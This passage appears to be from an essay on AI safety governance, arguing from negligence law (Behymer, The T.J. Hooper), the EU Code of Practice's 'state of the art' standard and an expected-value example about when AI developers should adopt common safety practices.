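Pledges also do not always predict what developers do. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model until January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new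 advanced models. A developer can delay or shelve a model without having promised to, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explicitly allows such decisions. Competitors and governments can plan around a firm pledge, however, if they expect the company to keep it.

### Custom in negligence law

Courts face a similar question when someone accused of negligence answers that everyone else in the industry does the same. In *Texas and Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903), a railway sent a brakeman onto the icy roofs of freight cars, and he fell when the train jerked. The railway argued that it handled the train in the usual way. Justice Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court, held that usual practice may be evidence of what people ought to do, but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it.

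*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) applied this rule to a new technology. In March 1928, the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale struck off New Jersey and sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs that received them took shelter. The T.J. Hooper and the Montrose had no working receivers, so their masters did not hear the warnings.

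The trial judge held the tugs' owner liable partly because he found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand upheld the result but found that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left the matter to their crews. Still, a suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and its value to a tug was obvious. Hand reasoned that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

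The two judges disagreed about prevalence, but their disagreement did not affect the result because there was direct evidence of merit. The tugs whose crews heard the warnings had taken shelter from the same storm. Such clear comparisons are rare in AI safety.

Under this rule, an AI developer could not escape liability just by showing that its framework resembles the other eleven. A developer without safeguards against misuse would be in a worse position, since all twelve frameworks in METR's study include them. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) warn in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* that developers may substantially increase their exposure to liability if they do not use industry-leading safety practices, which is a higher standard than average practice.

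Some scholars would give custom more weight in certain cases. In medicine, courts usually judge doctors by what their profession customarily does. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) suggests a similar standard for the parts of AI work that continue to depend on contested expert judgment. But in the near term he favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so custom would not be a defense.

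Epstein (1992) argued in *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* that custom deserves deference when the parties have a contract, because they can bargain over precautions, but not when the victim is a stranger. This distinction helps interpret METR's counts of eleven frameworks with protection against model theft and twelve with safeguards against misuse. Developers lose valuable property if someone steals their models, so they have good reason to choose effective protection. The victims of a biological attack would mostly be strangers to the developer. The theft count is therefore probably better evidence about how to guard a commercial asset than the misuse count is about how to protect the public.

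### "State of the art" in the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, a standard above common practice. The Code defines *best practice* as the methods that providers of the most capable models accept as best for handling severe risks. *State of the art* means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, so even a method that every provider uses could fall short.

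Germany's Constitutional Court had already drawn this distinction in its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, about a nuclear reactor, which compared several technical standards. If a law refers to the "generally recognized rules of technology", officials need only find out what most practitioners accept, but the law will lag behind new developments. A "state of the art" standard ties the requirement to the front of technical development, so general acceptance is no longer decisive.

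Following majority practice is not sufficient under either the Code or the rule in *Hooper*. But a court usually decides after an accident whether one precaution was reasonable, while a regulator must judge in advance which methods are at the forefront. That is hard when developers keep their methods private, and the most advanced evaluation available may still be a poor predictor.

The Code also has requirements that do not depend on what other companies do. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Only nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's study had capability thresholds, so common practice alone would not have produced this rule. It is uncertain whether the rule will work, because Anthropic found its own preset levels much more ambiguous than expected.

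California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" as well as national and international standards. A practice that spreads by imitation could become part of that consensus, and the law would then encourage more companies to adopt it. If regulators later counted the companies using the practice, the total would partly reflect the law's influence.

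### When direct evidence is missing

Developers must decide what to do about risks that nobody can yet measure well. Copying a common practice can be sensible in this situation, even if its prevalence is only weak evidence of merit, because adopting a useless precaution may do far less harm than omitting a useful one.

Suppose a common safeguard costs $5 million a year, and a developer thinks there is only a 20% chance that it works. If it works, it lowers the yearly probability of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The expected benefit is

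0.2 × 0.005 × $10 billion = $10 million,

which is twice the cost. The developer should adopt the safeguard although it probably does not work. It would break even at a 10% chance, so weak evidence can be enough to justify the expense. The same evidence would not justify releasing a more dangerous model on the assumption that the safeguard will hold.

The argument for following common practice is strongest for a new developer with few safety staff. A common framework gives it a list of threats that experts elsewhere have considered, and using similar thresholds makes its results easier for outside evaluators to compare. The argument is weaker for measures that are costly or that replace something better. A company that spends its whole safety budget on the usual evaluations may have no money left to look for dangers they miss.

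The argument also does not justify leaving out a practice because it is rare. Only seven frameworks in METR's study committed to bringing out a model's full abilities during evaluations, but a developer can see why this matters without a long accident record. It can test the same model with and without better tools and instructions, and measure how much the ordinary evaluation missed.
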